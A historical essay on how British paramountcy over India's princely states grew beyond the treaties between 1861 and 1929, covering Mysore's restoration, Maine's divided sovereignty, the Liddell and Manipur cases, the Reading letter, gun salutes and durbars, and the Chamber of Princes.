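British commissioners had governed Mysore since 1831, and its maharaja, Krishnaraja Wodeyar, was old and had no son. Canning did not send him a sanad. The sanads covered princes "who now govern their own territories", and Bell noticed that this wording excluded only Mysore. Bell quotes an 1861 letter in which Canning told the maharaja that his rights under the treaty of 1799 were personal and that even a natural son could not claim them. Bell was quoting from memory, but the omission of Mysore supports his suspicion that Canning intended to annex it.

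Bell thought Britain would gain little money by annexing Mysore. The state's revenue was about £1 million a year, and the British already received a quarter of that as their subsidy. He doubted that they could extract a larger surplus by governing Mysore themselves.

The maharaja publicly adopted a son in June 1865, although the government had refused permission. When he died in 1868, the British recognised the boy, Chamarajendra, and promised to restore the state to him if he proved fit to rule. The Chamber of Princes credits this decision to both the Viceroy, Lawrence, and the secretary of state, Sir Stafford Northcote, but it also quotes an admirer of Lawrence who says the boy's succession went against the Viceroy's wishes.

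Chamarajendra took over on 25 March 1881, aged eighteen. He had to accept an Instrument of Transfer, which set out what he could and could not do.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Succession | No heir could succeed until the governor-general recognised him |
| Payment | 35 lakh rupees a year |
| Defence | The British set the size, equipment and drill of the army; no new forts without their consent; free land for British garrisons |
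| Foreign relations | None, except through the British |
| Officials | No one from outside India without British consent |
| Economy | British Indian currency and no mint; free land for railways and telegraphs; British limits on salt and opium |
| Law | No change to existing laws or major change to the administration without consent |
| Europeans | The British kept criminal jurisdiction over European British subjects |

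The maharaja also had to follow any advice the governor-general gave him on finance, taxation, justice, trade or the happiness of his subjects. If they disagreed about whether he had kept the conditions, the governor-general would decide.

The annual payment had been about 25 lakh under the treaty of 1799, so the British were giving up governing Mysore while charging considerably more for its defence. They were also handing back an administration that they had spent fifty years building and that the maharaja could not dismantle. He was in no position to bargain, and even the Chamber of Princes conceded that the British were entitled to impose these terms because they had conquered Mysore and restored its monarchy. It objected only to political officers later using the terms as a model for states with a very different history.

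Other rulers welcomed the restoration. Sindhia said, "Now that annexation is at an end, we breathe freely". He added that this was true even when the British were discussing the princes' failings.

### Bringing up the heirs

A child's succession gave the British a better opportunity to improve a state's government than the clumsy method of deposing its ruler. In Udaipur in 1863, the regents for a young maharana defended one official who had embezzled 20 lakh rupees and let another, who had tortured and executed two prisoners, escape. The Viceroy gave the British political agent control of justice, police and finance until the maharana came of age, although the treaty of 1818 banned British jurisdiction. Bell agreed that the British had to act, but thought they should have sent in an experienced Indian minister from another state. Northbrook did so in Baroda twelve years later.

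The Chamber of Princes traces a settled policy on states with underage rulers to Lord Mayo, Viceroy from 1869 to 1872. Mayo told the princes of Rajputana, "If we support you in your power, we expect in return good government", and asked them for roads, irrigation, schools and relief for the sick. While a ruler was underage, the British could start on such improvements themselves. The Chamber complains that they also used these periods for their own benefit, for example by pressing states to close their mints. In Hyderabad, where a three-year-old became Nizam in 1869, Salar Jung was strong enough to limit British interference.

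When a succession was disputed, as in Baroda, the government could choose a child as heir and then supervise his upbringing. Some young princes had English tutors at court. Others went to special colleges, such as the Rajkumar College at Rajkot, which Mayo founded for the chiefs of Kathiawar and neighbouring states. By the time Lord Curzon was Viceroy (1899–1905), the government treated education as a condition of power. Curzon said at one installation that before the government let a young chief govern, it had to be sure his training would "qualify him to rule over men".

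Keen (2003), in *The Power Behind the Throne*, disputes historians' description of the late nineteenth century as a golden age for the princes. Working largely from the Political Department's files, Keen finds that the British put much more effort into preparing young princes than into supporting them as adults. They built bureaucracies on the British Indian model while the heir was young, then left him to find a place in a government that his diwan and officials already controlled. Political officers had little support from their superiors to help him, and reforms to court spending and ceremony had weakened his traditional ways of winning support. Many rulers relied instead on palace favourites and parallel administrations of their own. Some of the "misrule" that officials complained about may therefore have come from their own training of the princes.

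The schooling also had an effect the British had not planned. According to the Chamber of Princes, the new generation of rulers used their modern offices and trained officials to look up their families' half-forgotten treaties, and found that the Political Department was ignoring many of the terms.

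## How paramountcy grew beyond the treaties, 1864 to 1926

Most of the princes' treaties were older than the railway and the telegraph. As both spread across India, the British wanted powers inside the states that no ruler had granted. They sometimes negotiated for these powers, but more often took them and later argued that the rulers had accepted the result.

### Maine and the Kathiawar chiefs

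The legal theory behind the growth of paramountcy arose from an administrative problem. The British wanted to transfer charge of Bhavnagar, a state in Kathiawar, from their officials at Ahmedabad, in British India, to the political agent for Kathiawar. The Finance Department asked whether Kathiawar was British territory. If it was foreign, the government would need a treaty, not legislation, to make the change.

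Saksena (2020), in *Jousting Over Jurisdiction*, uses the government's files to trace the dispute over whether Kathiawar was British territory. The Bombay council decided unanimously that it was. The Company's directors had taken the opposite view in 1858, but Henry Durand, the foreign secretary in Calcutta, dismissed that as a confidential opinion that conceded nothing.

Henry Maine, the legal member of the Viceroy's council, disagreed with both in a minute of March 1864. He treated sovereignty as a bundle of separate powers, such as making war, administering justice and passing laws, which several rulers could share, although the leading English school of legal theory held that sovereignty could not be divided. Independence could not be shared, he argued, because only a ruler who held all of these powers was independent. He concluded that India had "every shade and variety of sovereignty"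 but only one independent sovereign, the British government.

Maine thought that who held which power was a question of fact, to be settled state by state. Where a treaty was missing or unclear, he looked at how the two governments had behaved. He found that the Kathiawar chiefs could try some cases and coin money and, most importantly, that foreign laws did not apply in their territory. But he also thought the British could step in to restore order, arguing that the great powers would not hesitate to interfere if a group of small independent states in Europe were sliding into anarchy. That December, the secretary of state agreed that the chiefs had a "modified form of sovereignty".

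The minute protected the chiefs from British Indian law. It also made their powers depend on past behaviour, which was risky because the British, as the stronger party, could change their behaviour at will. Richard Keatinge, the political agent, sorted the chiefs into seven classes. Chiefs in the first class had full civil and criminal jurisdiction, except over European British subjects, while those in the seventh had no civil jurisdiction and very little criminal jurisdiction. Some chiefs fell outside all seven classes. A chief could ask for more powers, and the British could take powers away if they thought he governed badly.

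### Usage, sufferance and political practice

In 1877 the Government of India stated that British supremacy had grown gradually through conquest, treaty and usage, and that "documentary claims may be set aside by overt acts". Its general rule was that if one side followed a practice uniformly for a long time and the other acquiesced, the practice showed their true relationship. Officials called this *usage and sufferance*, meaning the practice and the other side's failure to resist it. The Indian States Committee later quoted the 1877 statement with approval.

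In theory, the rule could favour the princes as well as the British. It even helped the many states that had no treaty, since long practice was the best evidence of their rights. But the British could stop a prince from doing something they disliked, while a prince could only protest to the British, who decided whether his protest mattered.

The British applied practices from one state to others. In 1891, ten years after imposing the same condition on Mysore, they declared that no succession in any subordinate state was valid until they had recognised it. They did not concede until 1917 that a natural heir in the direct line succeeded as a matter of course.

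The Political Department, the branch of the government that dealt with the princes, needed to keep track of these decisions. About 70 per cent of its officers came from the army, and they had no special training in diplomacy or administration, so they relied on handbooks. From 1862 Charles Aitchison published the treaties state by state, with a history of relations before each set so that officers would read the texts in the light of later events. Mortimer Durand compiled a volume of *Leading Cases*, which Charles Tupper, a Punjab official, expanded into the four volumes of *Indian Political Practice* (1895). Tupper's work drew general rules from decisions about particular states. He took treaties, statutes and court judgments into account but gave the most weight to the government's own past conduct.

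Officials called this body of decisions political practice. It worked much like case law, but the rulers bound by it could not read it. The government kept Tupper's manual confidential and in 1928 refused to show it even to the princes' barristers. Until the twentieth century the states also had to deal with one another through the British. A ruler might therefore lose an argument because of a concession another ruler had made years earlier, without knowing the terms of that ruler's treaty or why he had conceded.

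### Europeans, telegraphs and railways

In 1868 a Travancore court convicted John Liddell, a former commercial agent at Alleppey, of theft. Liddell asked the governor of Madras to get him released. The Viceroy had proclaimed the year before that the Madras High Court would try Christian European British subjects living in Travancore, and the Madras government's lawyer thought this had ended Travancore's right to try them.

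Travancore's diwan, Madhava Rao, answered with passages from the international lawyers Vattel and Wheaton. He argued that a state had jurisdiction over everyone in its territory unless it had agreed to give that up, and that Travancore had not. He also produced an 1837 letter in which the Government of India had said that Europeans living in a native state were subject to that state's law. J. D. Mayne, a former advocate-general of Madras, advised that Parliament could no more take powers away from Travancore's courts than from France's. A majority of the Madras council gave way, and Liddell served his sentence.

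Maine admitted that Travancore was right in theory. He suggested leaving its abstract right alone and stressing the practical reasons for sending Europeans to Madras, such as the state of native prisons. The Government of India was blunter, ruling in August 1871 that no native state could try a European British subject under its own procedure and laws. It got round the 1837 letter by saying that new legislation had removed the difficulties British courts had faced.

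Travancore protested again, and the British Resident supported it. In 1874 the government accepted his compromise, under which Christian judges in Travancore's courts, acting as justices of the peace, could try Europeans for petty offences and send serious cases to the state's own Sadr Court. Other states gained much less from the dispute. Tupper included the Liddell case in his manual, and for decades officials cited the case as proof that princes could not try European British subjects.

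Baroda's dispute was about a telegraph line. In 1873 the Government of India had licensed a British railway company to operate a line between two towns in the state. Ten years later it asked Baroda to let the Indian Telegraph Act apply there, explaining that the need for this "had escaped notice". The diwan, Kazi Shahabuddin, replied that Baroda had paid for the line, which lay entirely in its territory, and that British Indian laws had no force in Baroda. The government said that it had paid for the line itself, and cited Hyderabad as a precedent for applying the Act.

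For a while the government was willing to let Baroda pass a similar law of its own, but it changed its mind when it saw that the draft let Baroda issue the licences and make the rules. Baroda then stalled, and construction of telegraph lines in the state stopped. By 1890 officials were worried about accidents on railways that had no telegraph beside them, but the government still refused to allow any lines to be built until Baroda accepted the Act. Baroda gave way in 1893, though its courts kept jurisdiction over telegraph offences except in cases involving European British subjects. Tupper made a general rule out of this case too, although Baroda's ten years of objections were not sufferance.

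Precedent occasionally helped the states. In 1891 the government ruled that a state had to give up jurisdiction over its own railway once the line became part of a route to other territory. It then made exceptions in 1893, 1898, 1901 and 1902, each more generous than the original rule. It kept full control of the trunk lines. The main line from Bombay to Delhi crossed dozens of frontiers, and a trader whose goods had disappeared had to know which court to sue in. This was a good argument for a single court, but it does not explain why the income tax, customs and excise collected on railway land inside the states went to the railways.

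Some treaties expressly barred British jurisdiction, but the British exercised it anyway in cantonments, the military stations where their troops lived. Under rules dating from the 1860s, a state had to compensate injured mail carriers and pay the full value of any imperial mail that robbers took in its territory. Several states kept their own coinage despite British pressure to close their mints.

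Salt was different because the government did sign agreements with the states. To protect its salt monopoly, it paid them to stop making their own. The states later complained that it had pressured them into signing and had paid too little. By 1929 the Indian States Committee thought it impossible to establish whether the original payments had been fair.

Intervention reached its height under Lord Curzon. Many states' administrations broke down in the famine of 1899, and the British took over the relief work. The next Viceroy, Lord Minto, promised in a speech at Udaipur in 1909 to interfere only in rare cases, and warned against applying uniform rules and precedents to such different states. He still reserved railways, telegraphs and other "services of an imperial character" for the government.

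Ten years later Robert Holland, the acting political secretary, conceded much of the princes' complaint. He told a committee of princes and officials in September 1919 that the government had laid new doctrines over its original relations with the states as India became more unified. It had not always asked for the rulers' consent, he said, because it had often built up doctrines case by case and getting everyone to agree would have taken too long. He called the process benevolent in intention but "to some extent arbitrary".

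Holland added that nobody had appreciated at the time how all this affected the treaties. This is hard to accept, because ministers in Travancore and Baroda had told the government that no agreement gave it the powers it was claiming, and the government had overruled them.

### Manipur, 1891

Manipur was a hill state on the border with Burma. In the Indian States Committee's account, which gives only the British side, violent disputes there led the maharaja to abdicate. James Quinton, the chief commissioner of Assam, went to settle matters, with orders to deport the Senapati, who was the maharaja's brother and commander of the army. The Manipuris captured Quinton and four British officers, then beheaded them on the orders of the Senapati and the chief minister. A British expedition occupied the state, and the government tried and executed those it held responsible.

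The charge was waging war against the Queen. Defence counsel argued that Manipur was independent, so its leaders could not commit this offence. Counsel also argued that the British had attacked the Senapati's house without declaring war, and that the Manipuris were entitled to defend it.

The government replied in a resolution of 21 August 1891 that Manipur, as a subordinate state, owed submission to the Paramount Power, and that international law had "no bearing" on relations between the Queen's government and the states under her suzerainty. It claimed the right to remove anyone from a protected state by administrative order if their presence "may seem objectionable". It treated resistance to such an order as rebellion, and said self-defence was no more of an excuse than it would be for someone in British India who fought off a policeman carrying a magistrate's warrant.

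The comparison is poor because the policeman needed a warrant and the government claimed that it did not. People in the states were not British subjects and did not live under British Indian law, but the resolution required them to obey as if they were subjects. It also went much further than the case required, since killing prisoners would have been a crime on almost any view of Manipur's status.

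### What kind of law was it?

British jurists disagreed about whether international law covered the princes. John Westlake, a professor at Cambridge, argued that it did not, because foreign countries could deal with a princely state only if the British allowed it. In his view, Britain's relationship with the states had become part of the empire's constitution. Tupper preferred to call the rules "Indian political law", though he was willing to borrow from international law for boundary disputes and extradition.

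William Lee-Warner, a Bombay official who had competed with Tupper to write the government's manual, took the princes' status more seriously. In *The Native States of India* (1910) he contrasts Westlake's view with Maine's theory of divided sovereignty. He pointed out elsewhere that no legislature could make laws for both British India and the states, so the tie between them could hardly be constitutional. If the government wanted jurisdiction over a railway in a state, it had to get it from the ruler. But Lee-Warner also thought that usage could bind a ruler who had never agreed to it, and that practice in some states could serve as a precedent against others.

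The barristers who represented many of the princes in 1928 rejected both ideas. They argued that the Crown had only the powers each ruler had transferred to it by consent. In their view, usage counted if it showed that a ruler had agreed, and taking anything more by pressure was a breach of contract. This is the more natural way to read a treaty, but it is weaker as history. The barristers assumed that all the states had been fully independent when they first dealt with the British, whereas most had acknowledged some overlord. In 1929 the Indian States Committee decided in favour of usage.

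*Sovereignty and Paramountcy in India*, a legal study written after that ruling, does not accept the barristers' history either, but it finds a basic flaw in "Indian political law". If the rules come from practice, and no outside principle can test that practice, they amount to "whatever is, is right". The government never openly claimed this. It always maintained that it had a right to act as it did, and the study argues that it therefore had to let ordinary legal principles decide whether it had that right.

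Recent historians have paid more attention to the rulers' side of these arguments. Saksena shows that officials used Maine's idea of divided sovereignty to claim more powers, and that the states' ministers answered that sovereignty was absolute within a territory. They used this argument on many subjects. In 1882, for example, the maharaja of Keonjhar, in Orissa, insisted on his absolute right to catch wild elephants on his land without a British licence.

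Rulers also had domestic reasons for claiming sovereignty. In the early 1870s several Kathiawar princes invoked their "rights of independent sovereignty" to limit British support for local landholders, who were setting themselves up as rival powers. Madhava Rao and Shahabuddin were building centralised administrations at the expense of the old nobility, so a theory that placed all authority in the state suited them.

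These disputes also influenced the theorists. Benton (2006), in *The Geography of Quasi-Sovereignty*, finds that Maine and Westlake drew directly on material that colonial officials had compiled during their quarrels with Indian elites. In later work Benton argues that the British often settled such quarrels by suspending law altogether. Saksena argues instead that divided sovereignty drew both sides deeper into legal argument. There are good examples of both. In Manipur the government claimed a power, with hardly any legal limits, to remove people, but in Travancore it spent six years arguing about jurisdiction and ended with a compromise.

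### Berar and the Reading letter

The most famous of these arguments concerned Berar, which Dalhousie had obtained from the Nizam of Hyderabad in 1853. In 1902 Curzon persuaded the then Nizam to lease it to the British permanently at a fixed rent. His successor, Osman Ali Khan, wanted it back. The Viceroy, Lord Reading, turned him down in March 1925, and in September the Nizam wrote again to ask for a commission to examine the case.

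He conceded that the British controlled Hyderabad's foreign relations, but wrote that in everything else the Nizams had been as independent in their state as the British government was in British India. He argued that the dispute over Berar was therefore between two equal governments, since it involved no foreign power.

Reading replied on 27 March 1926, with the authority of the government in London. British supremacy in India, he wrote, was "not based only upon treaties and engagements, but exists independently of them". No ruler could therefore negotiate with the British as an equal. The British could intervene inside a state where imperial interests were at stake or where its government was seriously harming its people. The Nizam's title of "Faithful Ally" did not put Hyderabad in a separate category.

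Reading said he had to correct the Nizam because his own silence "might hereafter be interpreted as acquiescence". The government had used the rule of 1877 against the princes for fifty years, and it was careful not to let a prince use the rule against it.

His evidence was weaker than his language suggested. He cited Hyderabad's receipt of a sanad in 1862, the rule that no Nizam could succeed without the Crown's recognition, and the fact that the British alone decided disputed successions. But Canning had meant the sanads as a reassurance, and the government had made the rule on recognition itself. These examples show that the British had long acted as the supreme power, but they don't establish a right to do so apart from the treaties. In 1822 the Marquess of Hastings's government had described much the same claim over Hyderabad as tyranny.

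Reading also refused the commission. In 1920 the government had set up a procedure for referring disputes with the states to arbitration, but it did not cover anything the British government had already decided. Even where it did apply, the arbitrators could only give advice. Reading wrote that the Paramount Power had the right to decide every dispute between states and every dispute "between one of the States and itself".

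## Honours, salutes and durbars, 1861 to 1911

In April 1874 Lord Salisbury, the secretary of state for India, advised the Viceroy to be careful with the princes' ceremonies. He wrote that the British were bound to go on taking power from the princes, so he was reluctant to take away the observances they were used to as well: "They care most about the show; we care most about the power." In the letter, which Keen quotes, Salisbury bluntly treated ceremony as compensation for what the princes had lost. Officials had not always taken such care. A year earlier, Salisbury's predecessor had approved a cut in the gun salutes of Hyderabad, Mysore and Baroda.

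### The Star of India

At a durbar, or formal court, Mughal emperors had given out *khilats*, robes of honour that might come with jewels, horses or elephants. After the rising of 1857, Canning toured northern India and held durbars where he gave titles and rewards to men who had stayed loyal. In 1861 the Crown added a European honour, an order of knighthood called the Star of India.

The order began with 25 members, a mixture of leading princes and senior British officials, and gained two lower classes in 1866. In 1875 it had 38 British and 13 Indian knights, and 69 British and 31 Indian companions (the lowest class). Northbrook proposed fixed proportions that year that would still have given the British two places for every Indian one.

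A new knight of the Star of India received a robe, a collar and a pendant bearing the Queen's portrait. The portrait offended Muslims. He signed a bond that his heirs would return everything when he died. A family could keep a traditional robe of honour, as Codell points out in *On the Delhi Coronation Durbars, 1877, 1903, 1911*, but the Star remained the Crown's property.

The government used the Order of the Star of India to reward services such as Jind and Nabha's supply of troops in the late 1870s. It could also threaten to take the honour back. In 1870 the Maharaja of Jodhpur stayed away from Lord Mayo's durbar at Ajmer because of a dispute over whether he ranked equally with the Maharana of Udaipur. Mayo called this a deliberate insult to the Queen's representative. He thought a smaller salute would be too light a punishment and considered depriving the maharaja of the Star.

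The British resisted princes who wanted to found their own orders. When the Nizam wanted to do so in 1885, the Viceroy, Lord Dufferin, conceded that rulers could grant titles to their own subjects, but he did not want "every petty Rajah or Maharajah" handing out stars and ribbons.

### Guns and precedence

British troops saluted the more important rulers with a fixed number of guns on formal occasions, and this number became the usual measure of a ruler's rank. The government was already revising its list in 1865–67, the date of the British Library's *Revised Table of Gun Salutes for the Native Princes and Chiefs*. Most rulers never had a salute. Geographic Insights counts 118 salute states out of 562. Royal Ark's *Salute States* lists those that joined India as they stood in August 1947, with these hereditary salutes:

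| Guns | Rulers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 5 | Hyderabad, Mysore, Kashmir, Baroda, Gwalior |
| 19 | 5 | Udaipur, Indore, Bhopal, Travancore, Kolhapur |
| 17 | 12 | Jaipur, Jodhpur, Patiala, Cochin |
| 15 | 16 | Alwar, Rampur, Sikkim |
| 13 | 16 | Kapurthala, Benares, Bhavnagar |
| 11 | 30 | Pudukkottai, Manipur, Chamba |
| 9 | 30 | Rajkot, Sangli, Mayurbhanj |

The number of guns in a ruler's salute depended loosely on territory, military strength and lineage. The government could add guns for one ruler's lifetime, or allow a state extra guns inside its own borders, as it did for the ancient house of Udaipur. In 1898 it raised the Maharaja of Travancore's salute to 21 guns, praising his "unselfish subordination of personal to public interests". Travancore's hereditary salute was still 19 in 1947, so the increase was presumably personal to him. Mark Twain remarked that a prince would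 remit taxes to get a knighthood and do a good deal of work to get another gun (*Indian Royalty*, Twain's Geography).

The government could also reduce salutes. In 1873 the rulers of Hyderabad, Mysore and Baroda were receiving as many guns as the Viceroy in British territory, and more than the governors of Madras and Bombay. The government cut their salutes from 21 guns to 19, seeing a good opportunity because two of the three rulers were children and Malhar Rao of Baroda was fairly new to his throne. All three states had 21 guns again by 1947. Independent India also used the order of precedence before it abolished the princes' titles, and in 1948 it moved the Maharana of Udaipur above the Nizam.

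A ruler's salute also had practical effects. According to the Qatar Digital Library's *Russia and India in 1903*, it determined his guards of honour, his escort and the permitted size of his following at the 1903 durbar. A ruler with 21 guns could bring 500 followers besides servants, and a chief with no salute could bring 100. Most rulers exceeded their limit because everyone at their courts wanted to come. A file in the Indian government's archives, Abhilekh Patal's *Question of Extending the Privilege enjoyed by Ruling Princes and Chiefs* (1919), refers to another privilege, the right of rulers with at least nine permanent guns to import goods free of customs duty.

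When a prince met the Viceroy, rules governed his clothes, his weapons, his seat, the gold he could offer and where on the carpet the Viceroy would greet him. The Viceroy could change any of these to raise or lower the prince's standing. The Government of India's *Manual of Instructions to Officers of the Political Department* (1924) still had a chapter on honours, salutes and ceremonial, alongside others on railways and extradition.

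Officials also watched the princes' use of royal language and symbols. In 1902 Curzon described his "quiet, but unceasing warfare" against rulers who spoke of their "reign" or "throne", called their children the royal family or put a royal crown on their writing paper.

### The Imperial Assemblage of 1877

Queen Victoria became Empress of India in 1876, and Lord Lytton, the Viceroy, summoned the princes to Delhi to hear the title proclaimed on 1 January 1877. He feared they would go home angry if they had travelled so far, at such expense, for a title that brought them nothing. He also wanted to be sure of their loyalty in case Britain went to war with Russia and he had to withdraw troops from the interior. He relied on spectacle to meet both concerns, and told Salisbury that the further east one went, "the greater becomes the importance of a bit of bunting".

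Sixty-three ruling chiefs attended the Imperial Assemblage at Delhi in January 1877, staying in a city of tents laid out by rank. The site faced the Ridge, where the British had fought the rebels twenty years before. The viceroy, Lord Lytton, left the princes out of his state entry into Delhi. He chose a medieval theme and refused to use Indian decorations, though one frieze included a lotus among the English roses and Scottish thistles. At the ceremony, six trumpeters in medieval costume played a fanfare from Wagner's *Tannhäuser*, and the princes paid homage to Lytton in front of a large portrait of the Queen.

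The princes received gold medals and banners with coats of arms. Robert Taylor, a Bengal civil servant and amateur heraldist, had invented eighty of the coats of arms. Codell observes that the rulers now occupied the place their own subjects would have had in a traditional durbar. A ruler normally gave out honours in front of his nobles, but at Delhi he waited with other rulers to receive them. Anyone who knew the table of salutes could tell how each ruler ranked among the others.

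When Lytton spoke to the young Nizam about his loyalty and allegiance to the Queen, Salar Jung, the Nizam's minister, translated the words as "friendship" and "alliance". Lytton's interpreter noticed, and Lytton had the boy told that he also meant obedience and fidelity. Lytton then demanded a written acknowledgement of British supremacy and rejected several drafts before accepting one.

Other princes seem delighted in Lytton's letters to the Queen, though he had good reason to describe a success. He reported that Scindia, who was to receive the Grand Cross of the Order of the Bath, referred to the Queen by a word meaning the power to give orders that must be obeyed. Holkar, he wrote, said that India had been a heap of stones and was now a house. In September 1876 Holkar had written to the Prince of Wales that he hoped the princes' independence would still be respected under their treaties.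 Lytton could not promise this. He told Salisbury that Britain needed the princes' willing allegiance but "cannot afford to give them any increased political power". He did propose an Indian peerage for them, but the government in London rejected it.

### The durbars of 1903 and 1911

Curzon organised the next durbar, in January 1903, to proclaim Edward VII emperor. He made it look more Indian, copying the pavilion's decoration from one of the emperor Akbar's buildings at Agra, and he sat among the princes. A hundred chiefs attended this time. They joined the procession, and at the ceremony each climbed the dais, shook Curzon's hand and offered congratulations to the new emperor. The secretary of state, Lord George Hamilton, worried that this attention would give the princes an exaggerated idea of their importance. Curzon thought they had gone home proud to be "partners and pillars of the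 Empire".

Tens of thousands of people were still in famine relief camps at the time of the durbar, and Indian newspapers attacked its cost. The *Hindoo Patriot* called it "an extravagant waste", and some papers called it the "Curzonation". Princes had to wear their finery to durbars as a sign of loyalty, and according to Codell, they complained about this rule.

In December 1911 George V became the first reigning British monarch to attend a Delhi durbar. The Maharana of Udaipur would not pay homage after other Indian rulers, so officials made him "Ruling Chief in Waiting" to the King, which let him take part without having to follow them.

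Sayaji Rao, the Gaekwar (or Gaekwad) of Baroda, whom the British had chosen as a boy, caused a scandal when he appeared before the King in plain dress in 1911. He had dressed the same way in December 1902, wearing "the simplest of simple dress" to speak at an exhibition that the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation, held just before Curzon's durbar. Accounts of the 1911 appearance usually add that he bowed only once, briefly, turned his back as he walked away, and later apologised and blamed his nerves. The Viceroy, Lord Hardinge, took the plain dress as a sign of sedition.

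Nervousness might explain his bow, but he must have chosen his plain clothes beforehand. Codell calls them a form of political resistance, which seems right, although they are poor evidence of sedition, and the British left him on his throne.

### What the ceremonies meant

In *Representing Authority in Victorian India* (1983), the anthropologist Bernard Cohn treated durbar rituals as one way the British established their authority. In Cohn's account, a man who put on a Mughal emperor's robe became in a sense part of the emperor's body and shared in his rule. The British mistook the gifts for payments. They listed and valued each object, tried to give something of equal price in return, and sold some of what they received at auction in Calcutta. The ceremony looked much the same as before, but it now marked the recipient as a subordinate.

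A report on the installation of the begum of Bhopal in 1901 supports this reading. It valued the Viceroy's khilat for her at 10,000 rupees, and recorded that her own state had supplied it and that the gold she offered in return went into the state treasury. However, Cohn's description of the Mughal original may be too mystical. Codell mentions more recent research that found that workshops often mass-produced the robes and that the ruler had often never worn them.

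Nicholas Dirks, another anthropologist, used the phrase "hollow crown" for a kingship that kept its ceremonies after colonial rule had taken away its political power. Dirks studied Pudukkottai, a small southern state whose rajas had ruled largely through gifts. About 70 per cent of the cultivated land was held as tax-free grants, which bound the holders to the raja. In 1888 a reforming diwan, Sashiah Sastri, began to pay the palace staff wages and tax their land. By then officials had long been deciding which ceremonies the raja could afford. In 1867 they refused him 10,000 rupees for his daughter's puberty rites, but in 1870 they allowed him 20,000 to attend a reception for one of Queen Victoria's sons. Pudukkottai was in debt and under close supervision, so its history may not fit richer states.

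In *Ornamentalism* (2001), the historian David Cannadine argued that the British saw their empire as a social hierarchy as well as a racial one. In his account, they valued rank at home and looked for people of similar rank abroad, so a shared system of honours helped hold the empire together. Princes and British governors did wear the same robes of the Star of India. In 1897 Queen Victoria recommended the ruler of Kapurthala for an honour, although her secretary of state considered him a dissipated spendthrift. She pointed out that European princes who received knighthoods were not always spotless either.

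Many British officials in India were less impressed by rank. Curzon complained that in England any man with "a turban, a sufficient number of jewels, and a black skin" passed for a miniature Akbar. When Sayaji Rao took power in Baroda in the winter of 1881–82, 234 Europeans came to the celebrations, but only eight Indian gentlemen dined at his state banquet. Sir David Barr, the Resident at Hyderabad, wrote in 1905 that he never invited Indian nobles to dances and had discouraged them from entertaining English ladies.

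Keen argues, against Cannadine, that the British used the hierarchy to keep princes subordinate as much as to support them. Neetha Rani (2015), in *Rituals of Empire*, puts more weight on force, since all three Delhi durbars included a military review, and in 1911 the King reviewed 50,000 troops. Neetha Rani also argues that the British graded honours by rank to prevent solidarity among the princes. Cannadine is persuasive about the honours, but they did little to gain Indians social acceptance among the British.

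### What each side gained

Honours gave the British a cheap way to reward princes and a milder way to punish them than deposition. They also encouraged princes to spend money on imperial causes. By 1903 the fund for a memorial to Queen Victoria in Calcutta had raised almost 50 lakh rupees. The Maharaja of Mysore gave one lakh and later agreed to give another one and a half lakh when the fund ran short.

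British honours gave a prince standing among other princes, but his standing with his own subjects had older sources. W. A. Porter, tutor to the young Maharaja of Mysore, reported in 1879 that poor villagers dropped to the ground at the edge of the crowd, too far away for anyone to notice them. British observers liked to think that monarchy suited Indians, so they may have exaggerated such devotion. Even so, the villagers had nothing to gain by performing for Porter, and Mysore had by then been under British administration for nearly fifty years.

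Some rulers put this kind of prestige to practical use. For Queen Victoria's jubilee in 1897, Mysore fed and clothed the poor, released 79 prisoners and laid the foundation stone of a hospital in Bangalore. The begum of Bhopal gave 10,000 rupees to a fund for women's hospitals when she visited the Viceroy in 1886. According to a thesis by Vikram Menon, cited by Keen, people in Travancore and Cochin associated kingship with austerity and moral duty, and the rulers invested in development instead of display. Dirks's idea of the "hollow crown" does not describe these states well.

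The British often reduced a prince's ceremonies along with his power, as they did with the salutes of 1873, so the idea that ceremony compensated princes for lost power does not fit the evidence very well. A ruler who argued about ceremony might also be protecting his legal position, because the British could treat any practice he accepted as a precedent. In 1894 the acting Resident at Hyderabad introduced a rule that everyone should stand during the reading of a letter from the Viceroy. The Nizam asked to drop the rule because the Residency's files contained no evidence of such a custom. The Resident's assistant replied that there was no reason to stop now that the practice had begun.

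Princes cared about rank, but they did not accept it as a substitute for their other claims. The Indian States Committee received seventy replies to its 1928 questionnaire. Many raised matters outside its inquiry, which it forwarded to the Political Department. These included requests about precedence, salutes and titles, and claims to territory that the states had lost many years before.

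## The Chamber of Princes and the Butler Committee, 1921 to 1929

In the nineteenth century a ruler who objected to a British decision usually had to object alone, because the British kept the states from dealing with one another. In February 1921 the Crown reversed this policy and opened the Chamber of Princes, where rulers from all over India could discuss their common affairs. Six years later a group of princes asked for an inquiry into British power over them. The Butler Committee, which carried out the inquiry, reported in 1929 that it could find no formula to define that power.

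### Why the British brought the princes together

Ashton argues that the British first kept the princes as an administrative convenience and a source of revenue, but by the start of the twentieth century saw them as possible allies against Indian nationalism. Viceroys therefore began to consult them. Before his speech at Udaipur in 1909, Lord Minto asked the leading princes about the spread of sedition in the states. His successor, Lord Hardinge, called them "helpers and colleagues in the great task of imperial rule" and began holding conferences with them. The conferences became a regular event in 1916, according to Live History India's *The Forgotten Chamber of Princes*.

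The princes gave Britain a great deal of help in the First World War. In 1918 Edwin Montagu, the secretary of state, and Lord Chelmsford, the Viceroy, proposed to give elected Indians a share in governing British India. For the states, their report recommended a permanent Chamber of Princes with a standing committee, a written code of political practice, and commissions or courts of arbitration to look into disputes. George V (1919), in *Formation of the Chamber of Princes*, announced his assent to the Chamber in the same proclamation that announced the new constitution for British India.

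The British probably had a motive beyond gratitude. Elected politicians in British India would soon have more say over tariffs and other policies that affected the states, and an assembly of princes would be a useful counterweight to them. The princes also had reason to want an assembly, since they had no vote in British India's legislature and no representative on the Viceroy's council.

### What the Chamber could do

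The Chamber's 120 members elected a Chancellor. Maharaja Ganga Singh of Bikaner held the post from 1921 to 1926, according to Open's *The forgotten third chamber of Parliament*.

In his message for the opening, George V said that the Viceroy would consult the Chamber on matters that concerned the states generally, or the states and British India together. The Chamber would not deal with the internal affairs of any one state, or with that state's relations with the government. Princes could stay away, and those who came did not have to vote or give an opinion. The Chamber could therefore discuss who should have jurisdiction over railways in the states, as its standing committee did in 1924, but it could not take up one ruler's quarrel with his Resident, even though the British had built up much of their power through such quarrels.

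The Chamber met in private, and its decisions did not bind even the princes who had voted for them. Some of the most important rulers refused to attend. The Nizam of Hyderabad maintained what the Indian States Committee called "an attitude of entire detachment", and Live History India also lists Mysore, Baroda and Travancore as absent.

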